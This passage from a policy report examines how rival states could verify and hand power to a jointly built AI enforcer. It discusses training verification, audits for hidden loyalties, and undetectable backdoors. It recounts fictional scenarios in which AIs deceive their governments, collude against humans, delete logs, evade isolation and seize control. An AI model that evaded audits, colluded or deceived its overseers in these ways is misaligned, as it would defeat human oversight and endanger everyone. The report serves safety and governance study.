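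The layers that depend on people could provide some assurance with little preparation. Baker and colleagues expect states to be able to get around the technical layers until research advances substantially. One open problem they list is how to scan a finished chip and confirm that it matches its published design. Some chips can certify which software they are running, but *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) says that users lose all their security guarantees if an attacker extracts the secret key from even one chip.

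Much of this research assumes that a state wants to keep its models, data and code secret from inspectors. Rivals building one agent have an easier task, because both are entitled to see everything that goes into it. They can train it in a data centre that both guard. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, argue that many of the ideal technical tools are not yet feasible, but that more access, such as physical inspection, can often take their place. A joint project could offer almost complete access. But each side has to show the other its best training methods, which the other could use in its own laboratories if the project collapsed.

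Whistleblowers become less useful as AI takes over the engineering. Suppose a plot to rig the agent needs 20 engineers, and each has an independent 5 per cent chance of reporting it. The chance that at least one of them reports it is about 64 per cent. If AI systems do most of the work and the plot needs only three people, the chance falls to about 14 per cent.

### Repeating the training run

Research on checking a training run began with the problem of catching a rival that trains a forbidden model. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed that chips should occasionally save a copy of the weights in their memory. The developer would keep a record of each run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the network. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check that the saved weights matched the record, while the countries that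 produce chips tracked where every chip went. Shavit acknowledged that the design had unsolved problems. Hundreds of thousands of chips were already in use, many without the security features it needed.

Choi and colleagues worked on one of the gaps, which was how to tell whether a developer's record is true. They use the fact that a network briefly remembers its latest training data unusually well. For any document, inspectors can calculate

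memorisation = (average loss on unseen documents) − (loss on this document),

where loss measures how badly the network predicts the text. If the average loss on unseen documents is 3.0 and the loss on this one is 2.7, the score is 0.3. The score jumps just after the network trains on a document and then fades, so the jumps should appear in the order that the record claims. In experiments on small language models, the method caught a wide variety of faked records, for as little as 1.3 per cent of the computing power of the original run.

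Inspectors need the data and the weights for this test, which a company might refuse to hand over but a joint project would share anyway. The more serious limitation is that an inexpensive check will almost certainly miss a false record that is wrong about only a few pieces of data, and those few might be enough to create a hidden loyalty.

Inspectors could also repeat parts of the training run and compare the results, but the results may differ even if nobody cheated. Computers round numbers as they calculate, so adding the same three numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total. Different types of chip add in different orders, and the discrepancies grow as training continues.

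Srivastava and colleagues found a way around this. The trainer calculates with more digits than the final weights need and rounds the results regularly. When a number falls close to a rounding boundary, the trainer records which way it rounded the number, and the checker copies that choice. The researchers got identical results on three types of Nvidia chip with networks of 23 million and 117 million weights.

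If the results differ, the two sides can find the disputed step by comparing hashes of the weights halfway through the run, then halfway through the part that contains the first disagreement, and so on. For a run of a million steps, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then needs to repeat only the disputed step.

Researchers are still working on these problems. *OVIG* (2026) divides a run into intervals and has a committee repeat some of them, but it still has to allow for small differences between honest parties' chips. *SciCheck* (2026) deals with runs that start from different random weights, which can produce different but equally valid networks. It checks whether a run looks like something the declared procedure would produce. That standard seems too weak for rivals, since a state could put great effort into making a rigged run look genuine.

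Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, keep a tamper-evident record of every update to the weights and repeat a random sample of them. They tested the method on language models with 100 million to 2 billion weights, and at the largest size training took at most 19 per cent longer. The record can establish whether a given piece of data was used. They point out that memorisation tests are poor at detecting undeclared data, because a network that has learned all of the declared data may also have learned something else. However, the practical version of their system assumes that the trainer cannot forge or alter disguised software on its own machines, which a government that controls the whole building might be able to do.

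Sampling is also likely to miss tampering that affects only a few updates. If inspectors repeat 1 per cent of the updates and one side has tampered with 300, they have about a 95 per cent chance of repeating at least one of the 300. If it has tampered with only five, they have about a 5 per cent chance.

A could train the whole agent at home on chips it trusts, B could do the same, and they could compare hashes after every update. Choi and colleagues rejected full repetition for routine regulation, because a government would need as much computing power for its audits as all the developers it was auditing. But a joint agent is a single project, so repeating its training would only double the computing. The comparison would expose tampering by either side unless the cheat had corrupted something that both runs used, such as the data.

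The main technical obstacle is that Srivastava and colleagues got exact matches only with small networks and chips from one manufacturer. The parties would need the same result at a vastly larger scale, and probably on American and Chinese chips. Every exercise in which the agent acts and learns from what happens would also have to be repeatable.

### Tests and sealed weights

The parties would have to test the agent even if they had an exact record of its training, because they could not predict its behavior from that record. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to exploit known errors in the systems that grade AI answers, and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and the training data found the objective, and the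 fourth, which could only converse with the model, did not.

The rivals' inspectors would have the same access as the three successful teams, which is encouraging. But three successes against one planted objective are weak evidence that they could catch a state that has years to prepare and knows which tests to expect. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (2026) found that a loyalty confined to narrow circumstances can escape audits that rely only on a model's answers. Goldwasser and colleagues proved in 2022 that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, a trainer can plant behaviour in some models that no practical test will detect.

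How much a passed test should reassure a party depends on how much it already suspected its rival. Suppose it thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that its rival has rigged the agent, and the tests catch 90 per cent of rigged agents while wrongly failing 10 per cent of honest ones. A pass lowers the chance of rigging to about 2.7 per cent. If the rival has prepared for the tests and they catch only half of rigged agents, a pass lowers it to about 12 per cent. In the earlier example, where a failed joint agent was worth −90 and an ordinary treaty had a 30 per cent chance of lasting, a party could accept at most a 4.2 per cent risk of failure from all causes.

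Testing and verified training are therefore much more effective together. If both sides have repeated the whole training run, any cheating has to be done through materials that both can search, and investigators who notice odd behaviour can look for its cause in the training data.

After the tests, the parties would record a hash of the final weights and lock the file so that neither could change it alone. They would also have to prevent secret copies. Shavit notes that people can copy a trained model's weights without detection. If A kept a copy, its engineers could spend years looking for a message or situation that made the copy misbehave, then use it once on the real agent. The parties could remove A's advantage by each keeping a copy, but then both would be looking for such a weakness.

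Sealing the weights also prevents the agent from learning by updating them. If the parties allowed such updates, the agent in charge ten years later would no longer be the one they tested.

### What there is to merge

Dai's original scheme assumes that each AI has a utility function, but neural networks may not have one that anyone could extract. A commenter in the 2019 exchange argued that even if an advanced AI behaved as though it was maximising something, the function might be encoded in the network in a form that was hard to write down. A participant in another discussion compared AIs reading each other's code to people coordinating by looking at each other's brain scans.

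Dai replied that the AIs wouldn't need to write down their utility functions. They could isolate the parts of their networks that encoded these functions, then build an agent to maximise a weighted average of the outputs. They would probably still have to look inside those parts to settle the weights. If an AI's values were too entangled with the rest of its network to separate, he expected it to lose out to AIs that were nearly as intelligent but had separable values, because they could merge and coordinate better.

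It is unclear whether today's networks have parts that would separate in this way. Dai's argument about competition may be right in the long run, but rivals who need a pause soon would have to use the systems they have. The argument also assumes agents benefit from cooperating. Another commenter objected that a selfish agent does better by taking the benefits of cooperation without giving anything up. Dai answered that he meant cooperation with some mechanism to make it mutual, but the rivals are still trying to build that mechanism.

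Merging is easier to picture for models that learn from a written specification, because the parties could combine their two specifications and train a new model on the result. An agent with merged values would then differ from a joint enforcer mostly in its specification, which would direct it to advance both sides' interests rather than uphold a list of rules. Both agents would depend on the same training methods and could fail in the same ways.

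Another method would come closer to Dai's weighted average. Each side could build a grader that reflects its values, and the agent's reward for each answer would be

w × (A's grade) + (1 − w) × (B's grade).

The old problem of units would return if the two graders used different scales. The agent would also learn to get high grades, which is not quite the same as serving the parties, and it could get especially high ones by exploiting whichever grader was easier to fool.

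### From a specification to a treaty

*AI 2027* boldly claims in a text box that, with the written approach, two powers could jointly design a superintelligence that either carries out a compromise between their interests or always obeys their treaty. According to the box, this is impossible today but will be easy once researchers know how to align a superintelligence, meaning how to give it the goals they intend, because the ability to align it to a specification would also let them align it to a treaty.

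The claim is reasonable as a conditional, because a treaty is also a text that states what an agent must and must not do. *Treaty-Following AI* describes its proposal as building on the techniques that developers use to train models on constitutions and specifications. It cites Defense Llama, a military model whose makers advertised that its training data included the norms of international humanitarian law.

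Two differences still make a treaty harder. First, a developer can retrain a model that misbehaves. In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company gets its first trustworthy model only after training many untrustworthy ones and reading their reasoning to see what went wrong. Rivals can do this before they hand over power, but perhaps not afterwards. Second, a treaty binds the people who wrote it, and they will have strong reasons and plenty of resources to find a loophole.

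The larger doubt is whether developers can yet align a model even to their own specifications. Training might give a model a robust commitment to honesty, or only teach it to be honest about things its testers can check. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote in 2025 that settling such questions would require examining the model's internal workings, and that the techniques for this were not yet advanced enough.

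The 2026 research on narrow loyalties suggests that a model that secretly served one party could still pass tests based on its answers. Two governments that trained an agent on their treaty might therefore be unable to tell whether the training had worked.

### The deal that served the AIs

In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, two rival powers do almost everything a careful builder would recommend. Agent-4, an AI at the fictional American company OpenBrain, secretly no longer aims to follow its specification. It designs a successor, Agent-5, to make the world safe for Agent-4. China's leading AI also has unwanted goals, and by 2028 the American and Chinese AIs have agreed to support each other against the humans. Each then persuades its own side that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and an arms race follows.

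In 2029 the AIs propose that both countries replace them with a single successor, Consensus-1, whose goal would be for America and China to flourish. The two AIs design it and its hardware together, and the countries install it under international monitoring. But the AIs have built it as a compromise between their own values. It waits until mid-2030, when the robot economy has spread across much of the world, and then kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

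This scenario is fictional. In *AI 2027 Response*, Gatlen thinks cooperation between the American and Chinese AIs is implausible because their power is unequal and negotiating would be difficult. Gatlen also argues that Agent-4 might have hesitated to create a successor that might not share its values.

Unequal power is probably the weaker objection. In Nash's bargaining theory, a party with a worse fallback gets worse terms, but both parties still gain from an agreement. Friction matters more, because the two AIs would have to solve the same trust problem that the governments face, and do it in secret. If they can't, a sham deal is less likely, but governments that rely on the same AIs to design and check a joint agent would also have less reason to believe the checks work.

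The story points to a real gap in joint construction. Each government looks for signs that the agent favours its rival, so between them they are good at catching that kind of bias. They are much less likely to catch a bias that the AI advisers on both sides want. A government that asks AI to read the training data, review the code and interpret the tests brings a third interested party into the negotiations, and the advisers may influence the design more than either government does.

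*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (AI Futures Project, 2026), the fictional scenario that divides space 50/25/25, depicts a case in which only one adviser is loyal. Three AIs design an enforcer, also called Consensus-1, to uphold a public arms-control treaty and their own secret division of space. The loyal AI, Elara-3, tells the White House about the secret terms, and the White House accepts them. The other two tell their host governments only about the treaty, and China's leaders learn too late that their own AI has betrayed them. Elara-3's honesty protects only the United States and its allies, so each party needs an adviser that it has reason to trust.

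### Safeguards against the advisers

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, OpenBrain brings in several dozen outside researchers to investigate Agent-4. They take frozen copies of it from different weeks, isolate them and ask each the same questions about its research. The copies all claim the methods are too complicated for humans to understand. When the researchers press for details, the copies contradict one another, which exposes the lie.

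Rivals could question their advisers in the same way, but they would have to truly isolate the advisers from one another. In the darker ending, Agent-5 builds in hidden loopholes that let its copies in secure facilities pass important secrets to the others. Even effective isolation has limits, because the copies of Agent-4 came up with the same excuse without communicating. The rivals could counter that excuse by rejecting any part of the design that human experts on both sides cannot understand.

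The rivals could also use advisers that are less capable but easier to understand. OpenBrain replaces Agent-4 with a model that reasons in readable English, and uses separate copies to make, explain and carry out its plans. The new model speeds up AI research 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. At those rates, a design that took Agent-4 a year would take its replacement three and a half years. The rivals would need some weaker agreement to maintain the pause during the extra time, because they would not yet have a joint agent to do it.

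A review by both sides' AIs gives more assurance if the AIs were developed separately, because AIs with a common origin may share blind spots or unwanted goals. In the AI Futures Project's scenario, China's AI started out as a stolen copy of an American one. The parties could ask a third country to repeat the review with its own models, though there may be no third country with a model of comparable ability.

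Another option is to plant some harmless flaws in the design and see which advisers report them. An adviser that failed to report half of them would be either careless or dishonest. One that reported them all might still be hiding a real flaw, if it could tell which ones were planted.

Good records would make most of these checks more reliable. At OpenBrain, a fictional AI company, every member of the oversight committee must approve any change to the specification and can read the logs of every conversation with the models. Rivals could adopt both rules for a joint project, but they should store the logs where no AI can edit them. In the AI Futures Project's story, Agent-4 deletes the incriminating parts of the logs before Elara-3 examines Agent-4. The examination includes hundreds of tests in a week, but the human scientists still find the results ambiguous.

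These rules would probably lead the parties to build a simpler agent with a narrower task, since people could understand more of its design. That agent might be less capable than the AIs that advised on it, and each government would still have its own AI adviser. The agent could hardly restrain a party whose adviser could outwit it, so the parties would have to shut down or restrict their advisers before relying on the agent.

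## Transferring chips, weapons and authority to the agent

The handover is the most dangerous step because the parties may be unable to reverse it. If they find a flaw in the agent's mandate or training before the handover, they can stop and build another. During the handover, each side gives up some of the power that protects it from its rival, without being sure the rival is giving up as much. In his 2008 proposal, Dai did not say in what order the original AIs would transfer their assets, or what would happen if one of them stopped halfway.

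States could not avoid the halfway stage by transferring everything at once. Engineers would need months to replace the chips alone. Even if an instant transfer were possible, each government would still have to decide beforehand whether the other would go through with it.

### Replacing the chips in instalments

In the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo and colleagues describe a handover in which the American and Chinese AIs design a joint agent and hardware that can run nothing else. Chip factories switch to making these treaty-only chips, which show signs of damage if anyone tampers with them. Each country then upgrades its data centres gradually, so that both finish at about the same time.

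A government that changed its mind could delete the agent from an ordinary chip and load its old AI, but a treaty-only chip would not run the old AI. Such a chip might, for example, run only software with an agreed digital signature, with each side holding half of the signing key.

According to Kokotajlo and colleagues, a side that defects when the replacement is 30 per cent complete would have to fight all of its rival's infrastructure and the 30 per cent of its own that already runs the joint agent. It could not order the agent to stand aside, because the agent puts the treaty above any later order or attempt to retrain it. Once a large majority of the chips on both sides run the agent, a government would have to win a civil war at home before it could attack the other country. Neither side needs to trust the other's intentions or find every chip.

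### A simple model of defection

*AI 2027* gives no formula for this argument, so the model below is this report's own and is only illustrative. Let the rival's total strength be 1 and the defector's be P, and suppose both have replaced a fraction f of their strength. The defector still commands (1 − f)P. It faces 1 + fP, which is all of its rival's strength, including the part that now runs the agent, plus the replaced part of its own.

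For equal rivals at 30 per cent, the defector has 0.7 against 1.3. In general, the defector is outmatched once

f > (P − 1) / (2P).

| Defector's strength (rival = 1) | Share replaced before the defector is outmatched | Defector against its opponents at 30 per cent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 per cent | 0.7 against 1.3 |
| 1.5 | 17 per cent | 1.05 against 1.45 |
| 2 | 25 per cent | 1.4 against 1.6 |
| 3 | 33 per cent | 2.1 against 1.9 |
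| 5 | 40 per cent | 3.5 against 2.5 |

The early phase therefore protects the weaker side least. If a country twice as strong as its rival replaced its chips at a steady rate over a year, the rival would have no real protection for the first three months. In *AI 2027*, several months before the deal, the American company has five times the computing power of its Chinese competitor. If computing power were a fair measure of strength, China would be exposed until 40 per cent of the American chips had been replaced. Three months into the fictional handover, the new chips are still "a significant minority" of the total.

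Kokotajlo and colleagues suggest replacing the most important chips first, so that a country would lose a lot by defecting even early on. If 10 per cent of a country's chips run 30 per cent of its forces, replacing those chips gives the rival as much protection as it would otherwise have only once 30 per cent had been replaced. But the two sides would have to agree which chips matter most, and each would learn a lot about how the other's forces work.

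The threshold in the model never rises above 50 per cent, however strong the defector is. The agent becomes stronger than both parties combined only past that point, so until then they could still overpower a faulty agent if they joined forces quickly enough. When one party is twice as strong as the other, the agent can restrain either party but cannot defeat both in the range between 25 and 50 per cent. When one is five times as strong, this range shrinks to between 40 and 50 per cent.

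The parties might do well to stop the handover within that stretch and watch how the agent behaves for a year or two. The more unequal they are, the less room they have to stop there, and the more precisely they would need to measure each other's strength.

### First strikes and disloyal chips

The model leaves out surprise. If two equal rivals have each handed 30 per cent of their forces to the agent, a defector would have to destroy 46 per cent of the forces opposing it in a first strike, reducing them from 1.3 to 0.7, to match them with its own. If they have each handed over 60 per cent, it would have to destroy three quarters. A first strike is therefore more tempting early in the handover, although nuclear retaliation could make even a successful one disastrous for the attacker.

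The defector's easiest target would be the treaty-only chips on its own soil. It owns the buildings and the power lines, so it might cut off the electricity. Equal rivals would still be safe, because a defector that had replaced 30 per cent of its strength with treaty-only chips would have 0.7 against its rival's 1. But a defector twice as strong as its rival would have the advantage until it had replaced half of its strength, instead of a quarter. For one five times as strong, the threshold would double to 80 per cent.

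The same figures apply if the agent does nothing in a crisis because it can't tell who broke the treaty first. The parties could make the agent harder to switch off by giving it control of its own power stations and guards, but this would also make it harder to stop if it went wrong.

It would be much worse if the agent had a hidden loyalty to one side. Suppose the rivals are equal, the agent controls 30 per cent of each side's strength, and it secretly serves A. A then has all of its own strength and 30 per cent of B's, or 1.3 against 0.7. B now faces the odds that were supposed to stop A from defecting. The argument for gradual replacement therefore depends on how well the parties checked the agent before they installed the first chip.

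### Who should go first

Unequal progress also causes trouble. In the model, a party's temptation to defect depends only on how much of its own strength it has replaced. Suppose two parties each start with a strength of 1, and A has replaced 10 per cent of its strength while B has replaced 50 per cent. If A defects, it has 0.9 against the 1.1 held by B and the agent. If B defects, it has 0.5 against the 1.5 held by A and the agent. A therefore keeps most of its freedom to defect after B has given up nearly all of its own.

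Small instalments would limit this. If each side replaces 1 per cent at a time and waits for the other, neither can fall far behind unnoticed. They would also need a rule for shortfalls, since a late delivery of chips looks much like the start of a betrayal. For instance, they might agree that both sides stop all replacement when the counts differ by more than one percentage point.

When the parties are unequal, it makes more sense for the stronger one to start alone. A party twice as strong as its rival could replace a quarter of its strength before the rival replaced anything. If the rival then defected, it would have a strength of 1 against 2, or against 1.5 if the agent's chips stood idle, so the stronger party would still be safe. The weaker party would no longer be at the stronger one's mercy, and from then on both could replace their strength at the same pace. But the stronger party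 would be giving up its chance of winning a war, and would probably want better terms in return.

### Weapons and orders

The model treats all of a country's strength as running on AI chips. That is an exaggeration even in the hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, where, shortly before the deal, the robot army is far more advanced than the human armies but still much smaller. Armies today consist mostly of people and weapons that people fire.

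Suppose only 40 per cent of each side's strength depends on AI chips. Replacing 30 per cent of the chips then replaces 12 per cent of the strength, so a defector that began equal to its rival would have a strength of 0.88 against 1.12. A defector twice as strong as its rival would be outmatched only after replacing more than 62.5 per cent of its chips, and one five times as strong would only be level after replacing all of them. The parties would therefore also have to hand over or destroy weapons.

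The parties would probably want to hand over nuclear weapons last. Until then, those weapons would deter a first strike, and the parties could use them to threaten the agent if it went wrong. But the agent could hardly force a party to do anything while that party could still destroy the agent's data centres, so a government that kept back a few missiles for safety would keep a veto over the agent's decisions.

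Transferring authority poses a different problem, because people can disobey an order to cooperate. A general who disliked the treaty could send soldiers to cut the power to the new chips, and the technicians would have to decide whose instructions to follow. The parties would have to change their laws and chains of command before the first instalment, so that everyone knew who was in charge when the agent and the government disagreed.

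The parties could widen the agent's authority in steps. At first it might only inspect data centres on both sides, then refuse orders that breach the treaty, and much later use force. Each step would give the parties some experience with the agent before they took the next, though good behaviour in a weak agent is limited evidence about a strong one. In the darker ending of *AI 2027*, where the deal is a sham, the agent behaves well until nobody can stop it.

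### Hidden data centres

Either side could keep some old chips in a secret data centre, and Kokotajlo and colleagues expect both to do so. Once most of a country's infrastructure runs the agent, their proposed treaty would require using that infrastructure to find and expose the hidden sites. A government would struggle to hide a building that uses so much power from the system that runs its electricity grid. But this would work only late in the handover, and the old chips are most useful to a cheat early on. The parties should therefore count their chips before they start replacing them.

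The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, later estimated how complete such a count could be. In July 2026 it released Plan A, a proposal for delaying superintelligence until 2040. The plan calls for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). The project's *AI 2040* announcement stresses that Plan A is a recommendation and not a prediction.

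According to *Introducing Plan A*, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the project estimates that the two governments could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips, which would leave 150,000 missing out of every ten million. Most chips are in data centres the size of small cities, and the governments could find many of the others through manufacturers' customer records.

The hidden chips would hardly matter in a fight. Counting its original strength as 1, a party that hid 5 per cent and replaced everything else would have about 0.05 against almost 2 if it defected. The danger is that its researchers would use the hidden chips to develop a better AI or a new weapon. Kokotajlo and colleagues reckon that a hidden cluster with 5 per cent of the previous computing power would do research at about 5 per cent of the previous speed. They consider this tolerable for a short time, but in the long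 run it would favour whichever side was better at smuggling and spying.

Plan A relies on transparent projects staying ahead of covert ones. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with them. It estimates that the verification hardware would cost a few billion dollars initially, plus perhaps 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

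This reassurance depends on the open projects continuing to advance. If they halted completely, a hidden project would eventually catch up. If better methods kept cutting the computing power needed for a given ability by a factor of three each year, 5 per cent of today's chips could do in less than three years what all of them can do now. The hidden project would have to find those methods by itself, so it would probably take longer. Still, a slow, supervised advance may protect better against cheating than a total freeze, provided the joint agent is among the systems that advance.

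### A year-long handover in fiction

The AI Futures Project's scenario from early 2026 is the most detailed account of what rivals might have to give up in a handover. It is fiction, so its figures are its author's guesses. By the story's crisis in December 2027, there are three powerful AIs. Elara-3 is loyal to the United States. Deep-2 advises the Chinese government but pursues its own goals. Agent-4, an American-built AI that more than a dozen other governments have started to use, also pursues its own goals. An Iranian drone attack on an American company's data centre, followed by Russian and Chinese nuclear threats, brings the world close to war.

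Agent-4 and Deep-2 offer Elara-3 a deal in which they leave Earth alone in return for most of space. The three AIs settle on 50 per cent of space for Deep-2, 25 per cent for Agent-4 and 25 per cent for Elara-3 to hold for the United States and its allies. Elara-3's side would probably have won a war, but Elara-3 accepts the smaller share to avoid the deaths and the risk of losing everything. By the end of the month, the United States, China and the few other countries with enough computing power to disrupt a pause have signed a public arms-control treaty. A new agent, Consensus-1, will enforce both the treaty and the secret division of space.

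Consensus-1 has to run on most of the world's AI chips to enforce anything, and the AIs estimate that factories will need nearly a year to make enough treaty-only chips. The equipment for checking what ordinary chips are doing is not ready for worldwide use either. Governments therefore start with measures that inspectors can confirm in person.

| Period in the story | How governments enforce the treaty | What they give up |
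|---|---|---|
| Early 2028 | They switch off about 90 per cent of AI computing power and cut the high-speed cables between the remaining chips | Some AI services, with the economy in disarray |
| Spring to late 2028 | They fit devices that verify what servers are doing and install the first treaty-only chips | All AI research, and much privacy |
| From the end of 2028 | Consensus-1 runs on most AI chips | Faster AI progress than a "speed limit" allows |

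Shutting down 90 per cent of AI computing power does less harm than one might expect, because only 13 per cent was serving users beforehand. The remaining 10 per cent could cover about three quarters of that use. Companies still limit how much each customer can use and withdraw their most expensive models for a while. Some people fear economic collapse and talk about leaving the treaty.

The scenario includes no total for the loss, but if 90 per cent of the chips stayed off for four months and then came back at a steady rate over the next eight, the world would lose about seven months' worth of its entire AI computing power in one year.

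Undeclared computing power looks like the weakest point in the story. Intelligence agencies hope they have kept it below 5 per cent of the world total. But with 90 per cent switched off, 5 per cent would equal at least half of what was still running legally. The legal chips have also lost the fast connections that training requires, which the hidden chips would presumably still have. A government with a large secret data centre might therefore hold most of the world's remaining capacity to train AI, when no treaty-only chips existed to restrain it.

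The treaty survives 2028 partly because all three AIs keep telling their governments to stick to it. Two of them are protecting a secret share of space, so governments in a real crisis could not count on unanimous advice. According to an author's note, the deal could just as plausibly have collapsed into a world war, and the scenario follows the version in which it holds largely because that was easier to model. Kokotajlo comments that the sequence of upheaval and grand treaty feels a bit too fast and too optimistic, although similar things often happen in the war games his team runs.

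The two scenarios also don't count as separate support for joint agents, because the author took the idea of Consensus-1 from *AI 2027*. He first tried an ending without it, and then one in which it upheld the interests of many nations, but both ran into problems. He wasn't sure whether these problems reflected something real about the situation or just his own lack of imagination.

His most useful practical point is that the emergency measures in the story work only because people had invested in them beforehand. Governments might have avoided much of the shutdown if they had installed verification devices in every large data centre before the crisis. The highest estimate quoted for Plan A would add 1 per cent to the cost of new data centres, which looks cheap compared with turning nine tenths of them off.

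### The Baruch Plan

Governments have failed once before to agree on the order of a handover like this. In 1946, the United States was the only country with atomic bombs. On 14 June, its representative, Bernard Baruch, presented a plan for international control to the 12-member UN Atomic Energy Commission, and Andrei Gromyko replied with a Soviet proposal five days later, according to the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*.

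Baruch wanted an international authority to control atomic energy and punish violations automatically. According to the Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, the United States would reduce its arsenal in stages, but only after each stage of international control was in place. It would eliminate its whole stockpile once the authority could ensure that no other state was able to build a bomb (Carnegie Endowment, 2005). Gromyko wanted disarmament to come first. His draft convention would have required states to destroy all finished and unfinished atomic weapons within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021).

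Each side had good reason to fear the sequence the other proposed. Under Baruch's plan, the Soviet Union would have opened its mines and laboratories while the Americans still had their bombs. If the Americans had then stopped disarming, the Soviet Union could not have taken back what it had revealed. Under Gromyko's plan, the Americans would have destroyed their weapons before anyone could confirm that the Soviet Union wasn't building its own.

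The Commission approved Baruch's plan on 31 December 1946, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. Soviet opposition in the Security Council then blocked it, and by early 1947 it had no chance of being adopted. Meanwhile, the United States and the Soviet Union continued their weapons programmes, according to the Department of Energy's *international control*.

Besides the order of the steps, the Soviet Union objected to international control of facilities on its soil and to losing the veto over punishments, according to EBSCO. The Carnegie Endowment puts more weight on Stalin's progress towards his own bomb, which he tested in 1949. He might have rejected any timetable that stopped him from getting one.

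The episode still suggests that gradual steps are not enough, because Baruch's plan was gradual too. Its problem was that the two sides would have given up different things at different times, with the stronger side disarming last. In the model's terms, the Soviet Union's f would have risen while America's stayed at zero. Rivals with AI are in a better position because both have chips and can exchange like for like. If the stronger rival also goes first, it avoids asking the weaker one to make the first concessions, which Stalin refused to do.

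### The missing third party

Someone still has to confirm that both sides have completed each instalment and decide what happens if either hasn't. When only two blocs are left, this raises Dai's 2008 question, "who will act as the trusted third party?"

Building the agent jointly avoids this problem during construction, but the problem returns during the handover, when each side has to judge what is happening throughout the other's territory. Adding a third power does not necessarily help. The 2026 scenario has three AIs but only two sides, because Deep-2 and Agent-4 work together.

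A group of smaller countries that neither bloc controls could count chips and publish the results. Both blocs might accept the count, and it would help them tell an accounting error from a secret project. But the group could not punish a bloc that ignored it.

Plan A would instead have each side hold the other's new computing power hostage. According to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold a kill switch for computing power that the other had built since the deal. The two could also build new data centres within each other's reach, the Americans in Mongolia and the Chinese in Canada. If the deal broke down, each could then destroy the other's newest chips without attacking the other's homeland.

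However, the kill switches could make a crisis more dangerous. Suppose each rival has a strength of 1, half of which depends on chips that the other can destroy. Whoever pressed its switch first would have 1 against the other's 0.5, so each would be afraid to wait. The parties could remove this advantage by linking the switches, so that pressing either one destroyed the chips on both sides and left both at 0.5. They would then have to make very sure that a false alarm or a hacker couldn't trigger the switches.

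The other candidate is the agent itself. If two rivals of strength 1 each transfer 30 per cent to the agent, it holds 0.6 and each party keeps 0.7, so the agent and either party could together defeat the other. But the agent lacks this power when the parties transfer the first chips, which is when a weaker party most needs protection. Once it had the power, it would be ruling on disputes about its own installation, and an agent that wanted more control would have a reason to report that everything was going well. The parties would therefore need their own inspectors to keep counting chips until the last instalment.

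## Whether the joint agent is a guardian under another name

Once the last instalment is in place, the joint agent controls more force than all the parties that built it. Together, they have given a machine the position that each feared its rival would reach. Whether this is an improvement depends on how the machine uses that position and whether anyone can still overrule it.

### Singletons, by force or by agreement

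That position would make the agent a singleton. In *What is a Singleton?*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2005) describes a singleton as a world order in which the agency at the top can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control major features of its domain, including taxes and the allocation of territory.

The definition of a singleton does not depend on how the agency came to power. A world dictatorship would count, and so would a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligent machine. The joint agent could therefore be a singleton even though the parties agreed to create it.

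A singleton does not need a centre. Bostrom imagines a moral code that tells its followers to favour one another. If enough people followed it and could check who else did, everyone else would have a reason to join. Similarly, if every country's agents obeyed the same detailed treaty and refused to deal with any agent that didn't, they might together amount to a singleton, even though each state still owned its own agents.

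Bostrom discussed unification by treaty in his 2014 book on superintelligence. A reader's notes on the chapter, *Superintelligence* (2020), quote the benefits he expected. Rivals could avoid wars and arms races, colonise space at the best pace for everyone, vet new AI designs thoroughly and postpone other dangerous inventions. They could also enforce uniform regulations, including a guaranteed standard of living, which he thought would require some form of population control. The parties want most of this from a pause. Population control goes far beyond a pause, but an agent strong enough to stop a superpower from launching probes could probably enforce population control too.

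Dai thought AIs might form a singleton by merging voluntarily. Bostrom thought it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth would eventually form one, and he pointed to the long trend from bands of hunter-gatherers to nation states and international bodies. He thought better surveillance and reliable lie detection might help a singleton form, while wider use of cryptography might make some kinds harder to establish.

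A joint agent that can maintain a shared pause is by definition a guardian, because it stops others from ending the deliberation. The parties need to know whether it would only keep the long-term future undecided or end up deciding it.

### The powers that a pause requires

To stop an irreversible move, the agent must find out about it in time and be able to defeat whoever attempts it. It must also deal with newcomers, because a company that trained a much better AI ten years after the handover could outwit an agent whose abilities had stayed the same.

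Forethought asked how a dominant institution could stay in power for as long as possible, and concluded that it would have to prevent others from building weapons of mass destruction, creating an institution of similar strength, or leaving to colonise uninhabited parts of space. A pause would forbid much the same things, so an agent that only enforced the pause would also remove most threats to its own supremacy, whether or not it cared about staying in power.

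In one arrangement that Forethought considers, every person has a loyal AI watching them all the time. In 2022, it cost about $10 an hour to rent hardware with roughly the processing power of a human brain. At that price, watching eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, several times the output of the world economy. A hundredfold drop in price would reduce that to about $7 trillion. Forethought notes that the price of computing has fallen between 6-fold and 300-fold per decade.

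Forethought doubts that a dominant institution would need to watch so closely. If loyal AIs did all the essential work, nobody could bring the institution down by going on strike, and it could focus its monitoring on military capabilities and unauthorised spaceflight. A joint agent might likewise watch chip factories and launch sites and ignore private life.

How much the joint agent must watch depends on how hard dangerous things are to make. If better methods kept reducing the number of chips needed to train a powerful AI, people might eventually be able to train one on equipment small enough to hide in a cellar. The agent would then have to watch cellars or restrict research into those methods.

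Other AIs would be harder to watch than people. Forethought points out that a loyal AI may not understand what a much more capable one is doing, so a dominant institution might have to keep the best AI for itself and ban any better one. The parties would then need their agent's permission for every further advance, including advances that might help them check the agent.

### How long the agent could last

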